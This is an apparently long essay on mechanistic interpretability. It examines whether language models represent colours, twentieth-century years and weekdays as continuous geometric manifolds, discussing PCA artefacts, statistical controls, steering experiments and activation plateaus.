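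Coordinates need not match dimensions of determination, because the same manifold can have many coordinate systems. CIELAB locates a colour by how red or green and how yellow or blue it is, but we could equally use its hue and vividness, as an angle and a distance from the centre. A plot that shows hue running around a loop therefore isn't enough to establish that the network treats hue as a separate dimension. We would also need to know whether later layers can read or change hue independently of lightness and vividness.

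### Does one shade exclude another?

A network can assign equal probability to red and green, or process a sentence about a scarf with red and green stripes. If it represents each case by adding the vectors for the two colours, its representations of red and green don't seem to exclude each other.

Adding colour vectors can be misleading, as with two arcs in one image patch. If red is at 0° on a unit circle, yellow at 60° and green at 120°, the point halfway between red and green is (0.25, 0.43), which is in the direction of yellow at half the length. If length indicates how strongly a colour is present, an even mixture of red and green has the same vector as a faint yellow.

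The problem largely disappears if the loop bends through more dimensions. Add the cosine and sine of twice the angle as two further coordinates:

| Colour | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Yellow | (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, 0.87) |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87) |
| Halfway between red and green | (0.25, 0.43, 0.25, −0.43) |

The dot product of the mixture and yellow vectors is zero, so they are perpendicular and a later layer could easily tell them apart. This is only an illustration, but the loop that Modell and colleagues found also bends into a third dimension, and they judged that it was clearly not a plain circle.

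One can also reply philosophically that exclusion restricts which properties a thing can have, not how many possibilities a representation can leave open. A witness who can't remember whether a car was red or green doesn't think it was both. Exclusion has exceptions even among properties themselves. Jessica Wilson gives the example of an iridescent feather that is red from one angle and blue from another, and David Armstrong mentions a sauce that is both sweet and sour. A network limited to one point on the manifold per object couldn't represent the feather properly.

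So mixtures don't refute the claim that the manifold represents a determinable, but they do show that geometry alone can't explain why shades exclude one another. An activation can't be at two points at once, but this is true of any set of points, whether or not they represent colours. We need to know whether the colour part of the activation stays near the manifold whenever the text gives an object a single uniform colour, and whether it leaves the manifold in other cases. If mixtures of colours landed on the manifold as often as single colours did, a position on it would not be enough to identify a shade.

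### Colour without a shade

We can say that a door has a colour without saying which, as in "She painted the door a different colour." The door has a particular shade, but a representation of it needn't specify one. Evan Fales similarly pointed out that we can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles.

In Modell and colleagues' account, an activation cannot represent colour without representing a particular shade. The strength of colour in the activation scales the direction for the shade, so there must be a direction to scale. They therefore assume that whatever has a determinable has some determinate, rather than discovering this about networks.

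A network could still represent colour without a shade if the loop of hues is not centred on the origin. Each shade is then the vector at the loop's centre plus its own offset, and the shared centre vector alone could mean "has some colour". If the loop is centred on the origin, the average of all hues is zero, so an unspecified colour would have the same representation as no colour. Even with the shared vector, the network would need a further dimension to distinguish "some colour or other" from "grey", because the centre of an ordinary colour wheel is grey.

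This resembles a disagreement between Johnson and Ingvar Johansson. Johnson denied that red and blue have any common part that makes them both colours. He thought the special way in which they differ groups them together. Johansson thinks they do share the property of being coloured. The loop centred on the origin is like Johnson's view, and the off-centre loop is like Johansson's. Finding either loop in a network would show how the network encodes colour, but not who is right about colour.

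The studies of colour described above compare shades with one another, so they don't settle which arrangement networks use. A direct test would check whether activations from sentences that mention an unspecified colour contain the shared vector with almost no offset. Researchers could then remove the shared vector from activations for sentences about red things and see whether the network still handles "red" but no longer treats it as the answer to a question about colour.

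### How specific is a point?

In Funkhouser's geometry, red is a region, but an activation is a single point. If the activation for "a red car" lay at a typical shade of red, it would be the same as the activation for a text that specifies exactly that shade, even though "a red car" is much less specific. Likewise, if "red" and "scarlet" are two neighbouring points, the geometry doesn't represent the fact that everything scarlet is red.

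A network could represent red as the average of its shades. If red covers hues from −30° to 30° on a circle of radius 1, the average lies at 0° with a radius of about 0.95. Points closer to the centre would represent less specific colours, with "some colour or other" at the centre itself. But if the radius already encodes saturation, a vague red would look like a slightly greyish one. A better option is for later layers to define the region. If a weighted sum and a threshold pick out every point that the network classifies as red, scarlet counts as red because its points are among them. The hierarchy of determinates would then come from how later layers classify the points, not from the positions alone.

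It's also unclear whether networks represent maximally specific shades. Human colour perception doesn't seem to, since we can arrange colour chips in a series so that nobody can tell neighbouring chips apart, although the first and last are obviously different. Loyola and colleagues put the smallest noticeable difference at about 2.3 units of CIELAB distance. How finely a network can distinguish shades depends on how much its activations for a single shade vary between contexts. If the activations for two shades overlap almost completely, the network doesn't usefully represent them as separate points, even if their average activations differ.

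The limit may not be the same across the colour wheel. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that hue forms a continuous but uneven loop in models that process both images and text, with the hues people call "green" clustered tightly together. If the scatter is similar everywhere, the network would lose distinctions between greens before those between other hues.

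### Shades between the colour words

A language model that learns only from text might have positions for "blue" and "green" but nothing in between. The loop of colours that Modell and colleagues found could then be a ring of separate points that looks like a curve only because English has many colour words.

The results on hex codes weaken this objection. There are about 16.8 million hex codes, far more than there are colour names, and Llama's activations followed hue and lightness across hundreds of them. But Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activations just as the model was about to name the colour, so an activation between "blue" and "green" might reflect uncertainty about the next word rather than a shade of blue-green. A task that doesn't involve names, such as saying which of two codes is lighter or which is more similar to a third, would be a better test.

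Images show shades without naming them, and the vision-language models' representations of these shades formed a continuous loop. The greens cluster, which suggests that colour words still affect the spacing, as the paper argues, but the shape of the loop alone doesn't show that the words caused the clustering.

Even if text-only models have no shades between the colour words, colour could still be a determinable for them. Funkhouser allows dimensions with discrete values, and a metric space can have just a few points. Seven colours that exclude one another and vary in how similar they are in hue satisfy both accounts. The objection therefore counts against treating colour as continuous, but not against treating it as one variable. To show that the seven colours were unrelated features, we would need evidence that the network doesn't use their order or the distances between them, for example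 that learning something new about orange affects its behaviour on blue as much as on red.

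## Historical years and curves produced by dimensionality reduction

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 small arranges the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle at layer 7. This is unexpected because the years of a century have a first and a last, while orientations and hues do not. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, cite the same finding as a U-shape, which, unlike a circle, would not put 1999 next to 1900.

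To find the curve, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions that had high cosine similarity, rebuilt each activation from the directions in one group, and plotted the results with PCA. Neither the SAE nor PCA used the years as labels, so the chronological order must come from the network. The shape is less certain, because one of their grouping methods links any two directions that are similar enough. A group can therefore be a long chain whose ends have little in common, and PCA tends to draw such a chain as an arc.

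### Why ordered points form an arc

Suppose the activation for each year were the activation for the previous year plus a step of length one in a random direction. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the activations for two years is approximately the number of years between them. The years in this random walk are ordered, and nearby years are more similar than distant ones, but the walk is not circular.

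PCA depends only on the dot products between the points, measured from their average. For the walk, a simple operation reverses the table of dot products. Take a list with one number per year, double each number, and subtract the numbers of the two neighbouring years. The first and last years have only one neighbour, so their numbers count once instead of twice. The coordinates of the years along a principal component form a list that this operation only multiplies by a constant. Cosines have this property, because

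2 cos(*θt*) − cos(*θ*(*t* − 1)) − cos(*θ*(*t* + 1)) = 2(1 − cos *θ*) cos(*θt*)

If we number the *n* years 0.5, 1.5 and so on, the rule for the first and last years allows only *θ* = π*k*/*n*, where *k* is a whole number. Component *k* therefore makes *k* half-waves over the century. Its variance is proportional to 1/(2(1 − cos *θ*)), or about *n*²/(π²*k*²) when *k* is much smaller than *n*. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, the share of the variance that component *k* explains is about

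6/(π²*k*²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the same formula and reports that a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely followed the predicted curves. The result holds for any step distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as the steps vary in many more dimensions than there are steps.

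Up to an overall scale, the first three coordinates of a year are cos *x*, ½ cos 2*x* and ⅓ cos 3*x*, where *x* runs from 0° in 1900 to 180° in 1999. Because cos 2*x* = 2 cos² *x* − 1, the second coordinate equals the first coordinate squared, minus ½. A plot of the first two coordinates is therefore a parabola, with 1900 and 1999 at the ends and 1950 at the bottom.

Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves, which a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. The second and third components produce a closed loop with two short tails. The curve crosses itself where 1916 and 1983 coincide, and the years between them run around the loop in order. Researchers sometimes skip the first component, as Engels and colleagues did when they plotted the weekdays on components 2 and 3. This can be reasonable, since the first component may reflect only how strongly the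 concept is present. But a walk with no loop in it would also produce a loop in the second and third components.

The effect persists when the walk has a steady drift. If the network also had a direction for "later", the first component would match it, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the remaining components would behave like those of a walk without drift. They also analysed a walk that is pulled back towards its starting point. The components are still sinusoids, but as the pull gets stronger, the variance is spread more evenly across them.

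### Horseshoes in votes, genes and neural recordings

Statisticians knew about these arcs long before anyone looked for them in language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace the discovery to work on putting archaeological finds in order, and mention similar cases in ecology and psychology. Their example uses multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of distances between items and finds points separated by those distances.

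Diaconis and colleagues applied the method to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005, measuring the distance between two members as the share of 669 roll calls on which they disagreed. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues imagined legislators evenly spaced on a line from left to right, with each bill dividing the line at a random point. The chance that two legislators disagree then equals the distance between them.

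Given these exact distances, multidimensional scaling returns the straight line. But Diaconis and colleagues trusted only the small distances in the data, so they replaced each distance *d* with 1 − e^(−*d*), which is close to *d* when *d* is small and levels off as *d* grows. The line then becomes a horseshoe. If *u* is a legislator's position on the line, from −½ to ½, the first coordinate is proportional to sin(3.67*u*) and the second to cos(6.39*u*), apart from a constant shift.

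The horseshoe closes further when similarity falls off faster. If we solve the same equations with 1 − e^(−10*d*) instead, the tips curl inwards, leaving a gap slightly less than half the curve's greatest width. The plot then looks like a ring with a piece missing, although the legislators are still arranged along a line and the two extremes have almost nothing in common. The two components explain only about a third of the variance.

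The order along the horseshoe was still informative, and it mostly agreed with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, gave the members. One exception was a pair of Republicans who had identical ratings but whom the method placed far apart. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the group's 20 chosen votes, but never on the same one.

Geneticists debated a similar pattern for decades. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and others mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of particular migrations. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens (2008) showed that the patterns resemble the sinusoids that PCA produces from spatial data in general. Their simulations produced similar gradients and waves when neighbouring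 populations exchanged migrants at equal rates, without any population expansion.

In neuroscience, Shinn called such patterns "phantom oscillations" in 2023. They can come from smoothness over time or space, or from small misalignments between recordings. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for misalignments. Suppose many neurons respond with the same bump of activity *z*(*t*), but are recorded in different sessions, which shifts neuron *i* by a small time *τᵢ*. Its response is about *aᵢz*(*t*) + *aᵢτᵢz*′(*t*), where *aᵢ* is the neuron's strength and *z*′ is the slope of the bump. PCA can then find a component shaped like the slope, which is positive and then negative, although the neurons share only one signal.

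### Three objections to a curve

Someone who calls a curve an artefact may mean any of three things, and a different control tests each of them.

| Objection | Control |
|---|---|
| The shape exists only in the projection | Examine all components, and test for a closed loop in the full space. If labels guided the projection, reduce the dimensions first, shuffle the labels and hold out whole values |
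| The shape is real, but any smoothly ordered set would have it | Compare it with random points that have the same similarities (covariance-matched surrogates) |
| The shape is real, but the network doesn't use it | Intervene on the activations and see how the output changes |

### Shapes that exist only in the projection

The variance of all the components can show whether a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of the structure. The shares of variance below are for evenly spaced points without noise.

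| Arrangement | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semicircle | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Full circle | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 17% |

A semicircle and a random walk look alike in the first two components, but only the random walk has variance in the later ones. Noise in real data also adds variance there, so researchers should average over many sentences about each year before comparing the share of variance in each component.

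We can test whether the years form a ring by measuring the distance between 1900 and 1999 in the full activation space. These years would be close together in a ring but far apart in an open arc or a walk. Persistent homology is a more general test. It connects points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when loops appear and when they fill in. A loop that persists across a wide range of distances is probably not noise.

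However, the result of this test depends on how we measure distance. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) applied the test to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The data seemed to form clusters in a PCA plot, but the test found a ring. The ring was clear only with cosine distance, which ignores how far each point lies from the origin. About 94% of the variance was in two components, so ignoring that distance leaves little more than an angle, and angles lie on a circle whatever the data. For the same reason, cosine distance could turn a shapeless cloud of activations into a loop.

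Projections that use labels are riskier still. Suppose the centroids for the seven days of the week lie in a space with at least six dimensions, and no five-dimensional flat space contains all seven. Then the six differences between Sunday's centroid and the others are linearly independent. A linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any targets, so we can choose one that puts the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon.

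With the on/off format, for example, we pick an angle for each day and use the cosines and sines of the angles as weights. Wednesday, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), then lands exactly at its chosen angle. Seven days have 360 circular orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and a circular probe can fit all of them perfectly, including Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. A perfect heptagon in calendar order is therefore no evidence that the network arranges the days in a circle.

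The fit is informative only when the probe has fewer input dimensions. With *k* input dimensions, the probe has *k* + 1 adjustable numbers for each of its two outputs, and each output has to match seven values. With six dimensions it can always match them, but with two dimensions it has only three numbers for seven values. The researcher has to choose these two dimensions without using the order of the days. If the calendar order then fits better than the other 359 orders, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 360.

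A circular probe for the days of the week is better tested on a day left out of the fit, because new prompts about the same seven days are not enough. A probe that maps Monday's centroid to Monday's corner of a heptagon will also map new sentences about Monday close to that corner, even if the order of the days is arbitrary. When the probe is fitted on only six days, it will place the seventh in the remaining gap if the days really lie on a circle, but it usually won't if their centroids are in general position.

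### Shapes that any ordered set would have

Shuffling the year labels can't show whether the arc is specific to years. Chronological order will fit the arc better than nearly every shuffled order, but so will the order of steps in a random walk, which also forms an arc. We need to compare the years with data that has the same smooth order but none of their other structure.

One way to test whether an arc shows more than smooth order is to measure the average similarity between the activations for two years at each separation, from one year to 99, and then generate random points with the same similarities. The random points go through the same analysis as the real activations, including any choice of which components to plot. If they produce equally good arcs, the arc is not evidence of anything beyond smooth order. If the real years form a tighter ring than the random points or group by decade,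 that structure needs its own explanation.

Geneticists have tried building the expected smoothness into the method. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines PCA with a model in which genetic similarity declines with distance, so that the components can reflect population structure that distance doesn't explain. A version for years would replace geographic distance with time.

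Engels and colleagues' irreducibility tests would probably not help here, because the arc of a random walk should pass them. No rotation makes the arc's two coordinates independent, and no line passes close to most of its points.

Tiblias and colleagues compare specific shapes directly, using a method they call supervised multidimensional scaling. They observe that PCA misses a structure when it doesn't lie along the directions of greatest variance, so they let the labels guide the search. The researcher first chooses a shape, which determines how far apart every two values should be. If *δ* is the separation between two years as a fraction of the full range, the distance is *δ* for a line, 2 sin(π*δ*/2) for a semicircle, and 2 sin(π × min(*δ*, 1 − *δ*)) for a circle. For unordered clusters, it is 0 for equal values and 1 for different ones. The method then looks for a linear map *W* that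 minimises

Σ (‖*W*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)‖² − *dᵢⱼ*²)²

where *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are activations, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance that the chosen shape requires, and the sum covers all pairs. The score, called stress, measures the remaining mismatch on held-out activations, and the shape with the lowest stress is the best candidate.

They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on dates, times of day, durations and historical events. For the events, they gave a model sentences such as "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope" and asked which of three people was the oldest. Because different shapes often have similar scores, they used repeated cross-validation and preferred a shape only if its average score was the best and differed significantly from that of every alternative.

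A good fit on held-out years is only weak evidence that the years have the fitted shape. Suppose the years form a random walk with perpendicular steps, and we fit a map on the even years and test it on the odd ones. The map can send each step in any direction, so it can fit the even years to a line, a semicircle or a circle equally well. If we choose the smallest map that fits, each odd year lands exactly halfway between its neighbours. For a circle of 100 years, that is only 0.2% of the radius from the correct point. All three shapes therefore pass the test with almost no stress, even though the walk has none of them. A random split of prompts has the same weakness, because most held-out dates are close to dates in the training half.

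It is better to test the map on years held out from the end of the range. If the years lie on a real line or circle in a few dimensions, a map fitted on 1900 to 1979 will continue it through the last 20 years. In a random walk, the later steps are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the map puts all 20 years at the position of 1979. A network could also fail this test because its curve keeps turning into new dimensions. Its activations would then still encode the year, but not as a semicircle.

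The smooth order of the years in GPT-2 means that the network represents 1950 as more similar to 1951 than to 1980, which unrelated on/off features would not do. This supports the claim that the activations encode the year as an ordered quantity. It doesn't support the claim that the network stores the years on a ring or a U, because dimensionality reduction would give that plot for almost any smooth sequence.

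### Shapes that the network doesn't use

A real curve may also play no part in the network's computation. Engels and colleagues cite a case in GPT-2, where Hanna and others found that the representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U that is not causal.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, tested whether a small network uses the components that PCA finds in its representations. The network predicts properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons, and its representations of these numbers form a helix in a PCA plot. They knew of the work on phantom oscillations and gave two arguments that their components were meaningful. When they kept only the first few components and set the rest to zero, the network still predicted binding energies nearly as well. The plots also separated even numbers from odd ones, which smoothness alone would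 not do.

The even-odd split is stronger evidence against the objection about smooth order than the retained accuracy is. The first few components of any smooth sequence already contain its order, and binding energy mostly rises steadily with the number of particles, so a network could predict binding energy well from those components without using the helix.

Their most direct evidence came from changing the helix. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and increasing its radius made the arcs in the predictions sharper. They compared these effects to two terms in a standard formula for binding energy, one for the volume of the nucleus and one for the imbalance between protons and neutrons.

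Tiblias and colleagues used a less specific intervention. They added noise to the subspaces their method had identified, and the models answered worse, whereas the same amount of noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. So the models use information in these subspaces. But noise would damage any representation of a date, whatever its shape, so the result doesn't show that the models use the curve.

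Engels and colleagues ran their causal tests on days and months. A researcher could test years by moving an activation for 1920 along the curve to 1940 and checking whether the model then compares dates as if the text had said 1940. A second test could compare the point halfway along the curve with the point halfway along the straight line between the two years. If the network uses the curve, the first point should behave like 1930 and the second less like any particular year.

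## Days of the week as a continuous ring or seven points

The point halfway along a curve of years from 1920 to 1940 should mean 1930, but the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday could mean midnight, uncertainty about which day it is, or nothing. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2024, but they mostly studied the same circle of weekdays in similar models, so their results are easy to compare.

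### The discovery of the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how hard each was to split into simpler features. The weekday group ranked ninth, ahead of the years of the twentieth century (15th) and the months (28th).

The score combines two measurements on two-dimensional projections of each group's activations. The separability index measures how much information the two coordinates carry about each other when the plane is rotated to make that amount as small as possible. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. A high mixture index suggests that the group consists of features that never occur together, because many points would then lie where one of those features is zero.

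Neither measurement distinguishes a continuous ring from seven points. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to any one line. A line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon, so if all days are equally common, the index is 29%. For a continuous ring, it is about 22% at the distance that Engels and colleagues allowed. The measurements also don't rule out seven separate on/off features, because they depend on the choice of plane. In the full space of the on/off format, six of the seven days have a zero in any given position, so the index is 86%. Projecting the same seven points onto a plane as a heptagon lowers it to 29%.

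Engels and colleagues wrote that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. To test whether activations could fall in these gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the same plane as the unmodified day names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that the model's circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

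This was suggestive, but they didn't compare the shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time, or test whether the shifts affected the model's behaviour. They also intervened on the circle to test whether the model uses it for calendar arithmetic, but recorded only how the model scored the possible answers. Those answers were all whole days, so the interventions can't show whether a position between two days has a meaning of its own.

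### Steering along a curve through the days

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., May 2026) seemed to offer much stronger evidence for a continuous ring. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve, through the seven resulting centroids. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for each of the seven days and for everything else combined.

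Distances between days along the activation curve and the output curve had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when the researchers measured the activation distances in a straight line. However, the correlation depends on where the seven centroids are and on the curve that the researchers drew through them. Any two evenly spaced rings with the days in the same order have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the network does with the arcs between the days, because each pair of days is the same number of steps apart on both rings. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the same work, describes the activations as seven clusters in a circle, which the researchers modelled with a one-dimensional curve.

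Wurgaft and colleagues tested the arcs more directly with steering experiments, in which they replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two centroids. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they followed a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

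They also reversed the procedure by choosing a smooth path through the outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). But a path that has to produce Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn will pass near those four centroids whether or not the arcs between them represent anything.

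These results are a good reason to steer along the curve rather than across the ring, but they are weaker evidence of a continuum. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced activations at layer 28 of 32, at the position where the model was about to answer. Changing an activation there fairly directly changes the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next word.

For example, suppose that the logit for Thursday minus the logit for Wednesday, *d*, rises steadily from −4 to 4 as we move from Wednesday to Thursday. If we ignore all other words, the probability of Thursday is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 2% at the start, 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, 88% at three quarters and 98% at the end. So, as with Bhalla and colleagues' steering between days, the transition could be smooth even if the network had a separate feature for each day. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge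 that all their experiments manipulated outputs directly, and leave manipulating intermediate quantities to future work.

### Steering early in the network

Intervening at an earlier layer can teach us more about how the network uses a position between two days, because more layers process the activation afterward. In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim built the same kind of curve at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." To move Monday to another point on the curve, they subtracted Monday's centroid from the activation at the word "Monday" and added the new point. They then measured the effect at the full stop, both on the layer 28 activation and on the model's predictions.

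They chose plain sentences because calendar questions almost force the model to name a day, and a forced choice between seven words could make any representation look discrete. The seven weekday names accounted for 74% of the next-word probability after a calendar question, but only 2% after the plain sentences.

As Gupta and colleagues moved around the ring in equal steps, the model's predictions barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. When they steered at layer 28, the predictions changed much more smoothly. Both results held when they used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

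They also manipulate different quantities. In a calendar question, the model represents the given day at the weekday's name and the answer at the final position. Steering at the weekday's name produced the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never by layer 22. Steering at the final position had no effect until layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The smooth curve at layer 28 is therefore a curve of the model's answers, and the staircase shows how later layers process a day named in the text.

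### Activation plateaus

Gupta and colleagues also measured the network's sensitivity at each point on a grid covering the ring, its interior and some of the space outside. They used the overall size of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each number in a later activation changes with each number in an earlier one. This size summarises the sensitivity to small changes in any direction. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from them like spokes.

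Their interpretation of this pattern depends on earlier work on activation plateaus. Heimersheim and other researchers had found that a small change to an ordinary activation often has little effect on a language model, while a slightly larger change can suddenly have a big one. Activations from real inputs tend to lie in these flat regions, or plateaus, so Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is typical of real text. By this standard, the seven weekdays are typical, unlike points on the arcs between them.

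The pattern is stronger for nudges along the ring. For these nudges, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the weekdays as at them, Mistral 7B 6.7 times, and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, 1.3 times. Overall sensitivity differed by only 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and 1% in GPT-2 XL. If the arcs were simply unlike anything the network encounters, we might expect a clearer difference for nudges in other directions.

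High sensitivity along the ring alone could also arise if a later layer that only needs the day applies thresholds to a continuously varying position, as a person does when they read "Tuesday, 11:40 pm" and write down "Tuesday". This would produce a staircase with seven steps even if the activation at layer 2 could represent times between the days. So the steps show that later layers sort positions into seven classes, but we need other evidence to tell whether the positions in between ever occur.

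Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that real text produces. The high sensitivity might also be specific to the spline. If the network had its own path from Tuesday to Wednesday through a different part of activation space, the spline could miss it.

They also tested whether the pattern was a side effect of the vocabulary. Moving around the ring changes the logits of the weekday names a lot, even when those names are very unlikely to come next, so the seven steps might just reflect seven words becoming more and less likely in turn. They removed 14 weekday tokens from the output, two for each name, one with a leading space and one without. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit.) The response became much smaller but still had seven peaks. The tokens whose logits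 followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' were.

The output vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the input vocabulary could still matter. At layer 2, the activation at "Tuesday" probably reflects mostly the word itself, because the network has done little to combine it with the context. There are only seven such words, so a continuum there would be surprising. Looking for texts that could move the activation into the arcs is more informative.

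### Time of day

Engels and colleagues had proposed that points between two weekdays on the ring represent time of day, which is the most natural candidate. If the ring represented time continuously, with noon at the centre of each day's 51.4° segment, midnight would lie about 26° from noon.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 9 pm on Tuesday", with 22 hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's name. Earlier hours shifted it towards the previous day and later hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but never by more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, so a shift towards the next day doesn't necessarily carry information about the hour.

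The model did represent the hour, but mostly outside the plane of the weekday ring. The direction along which the activations varied most tracked the hour and was at 88° to that plane. 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the plane.

They then tested whether the small shift within the plane affects what the model does. The model read sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and predicted an hour. Moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). They also took the difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that ran along the ring, and applied a change of the same size in the remaining direction. This moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The comparison is convincing because it shows that a change of this size can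 affect the prediction, but has almost no effect when made along the ring.

### Uncertainty between two days

The arcs might instead represent uncertainty, which would fit the smooth change in probabilities that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the pair of days and how strongly the sentence favoured one day over the other. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

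As a sentence became less decisive between two days, the activations moved towards the centre but mostly stayed close to the spoke of one of those days. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their average angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.22 of the angle between neighbouring days. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay near that day's spoke instead. If the network averaged the two days, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would point towards Tuesday, at 62% of the usual distance from the centre, just as the average of red and green looked like a faint yellow.

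This fits Olah's account of a circular feature, in which a weaker feature lies closer to the centre. Five other wordings of the uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart.

The result is less clear for neighbouring days, which matter most for whether the days form a continuum. Their spokes are so close together that the two groups of activations did not separate cleanly. The phrase "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" also describes a flight that leaves on both days, rather than one flight whose day is unknown. The sentences that gave odds or percentages come closer to expressing uncertainty, and their activations also stayed near the spokes.

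### Weekdays in ordinary text

Prompts written by researchers may not reveal what the arcs are for, so Gupta and colleagues also looked at ordinary web text. They collected 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of these to find the plane of the ring and plotted the rest.

Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the days at first seemed to form a continuous ring. But this scatter might arise because the text before the weekday shifts the whole ring, so that Tuesday in one context lands where Wednesday lies in another.

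To check, they replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with identical preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each, removing any shift the days shared. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had moved the ring as a whole, mostly without turning it.

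This is good evidence that ordinary text leaves the arcs nearly empty at the position of the weekday's name. But Llama reads text from left to right, so the activation at "Tuesday" in "Tuesday night" can't reflect the word "night". The excerpts would cover phrases that give the time before the day, such as "in the early hours of Wednesday", but not phrases that give it after. A network could in principle represent a time between two days at a later position. That seems unlikely for this ring, because Gupta and colleagues found that the ring in the same plane shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the weekday's name, and that the day is mostly hard to read there. Their finding doesn't exclude a different representation of time.

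Points can also lie on a circle with nothing between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace such circles to how often words occur together, and this can produce a circle from only seven words.

### A variable whose intermediate values occur

The weekday tests would mean less if no representation could pass them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity with obvious intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta language model, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, so it had inferred the distribution's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Sarfati and colleagues call what the model has inferred a belief.

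Researchers varied the mean of a list of numbers from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and the activations formed a smooth curve. When they fixed the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, the activations formed a second curve. They call these curves belief manifolds. They used nine values of the mean but could have used others, because a list of numbers around 337 is as easy to produce as one around 350. Inputs that fall between Tuesday and Wednesday are harder to produce.

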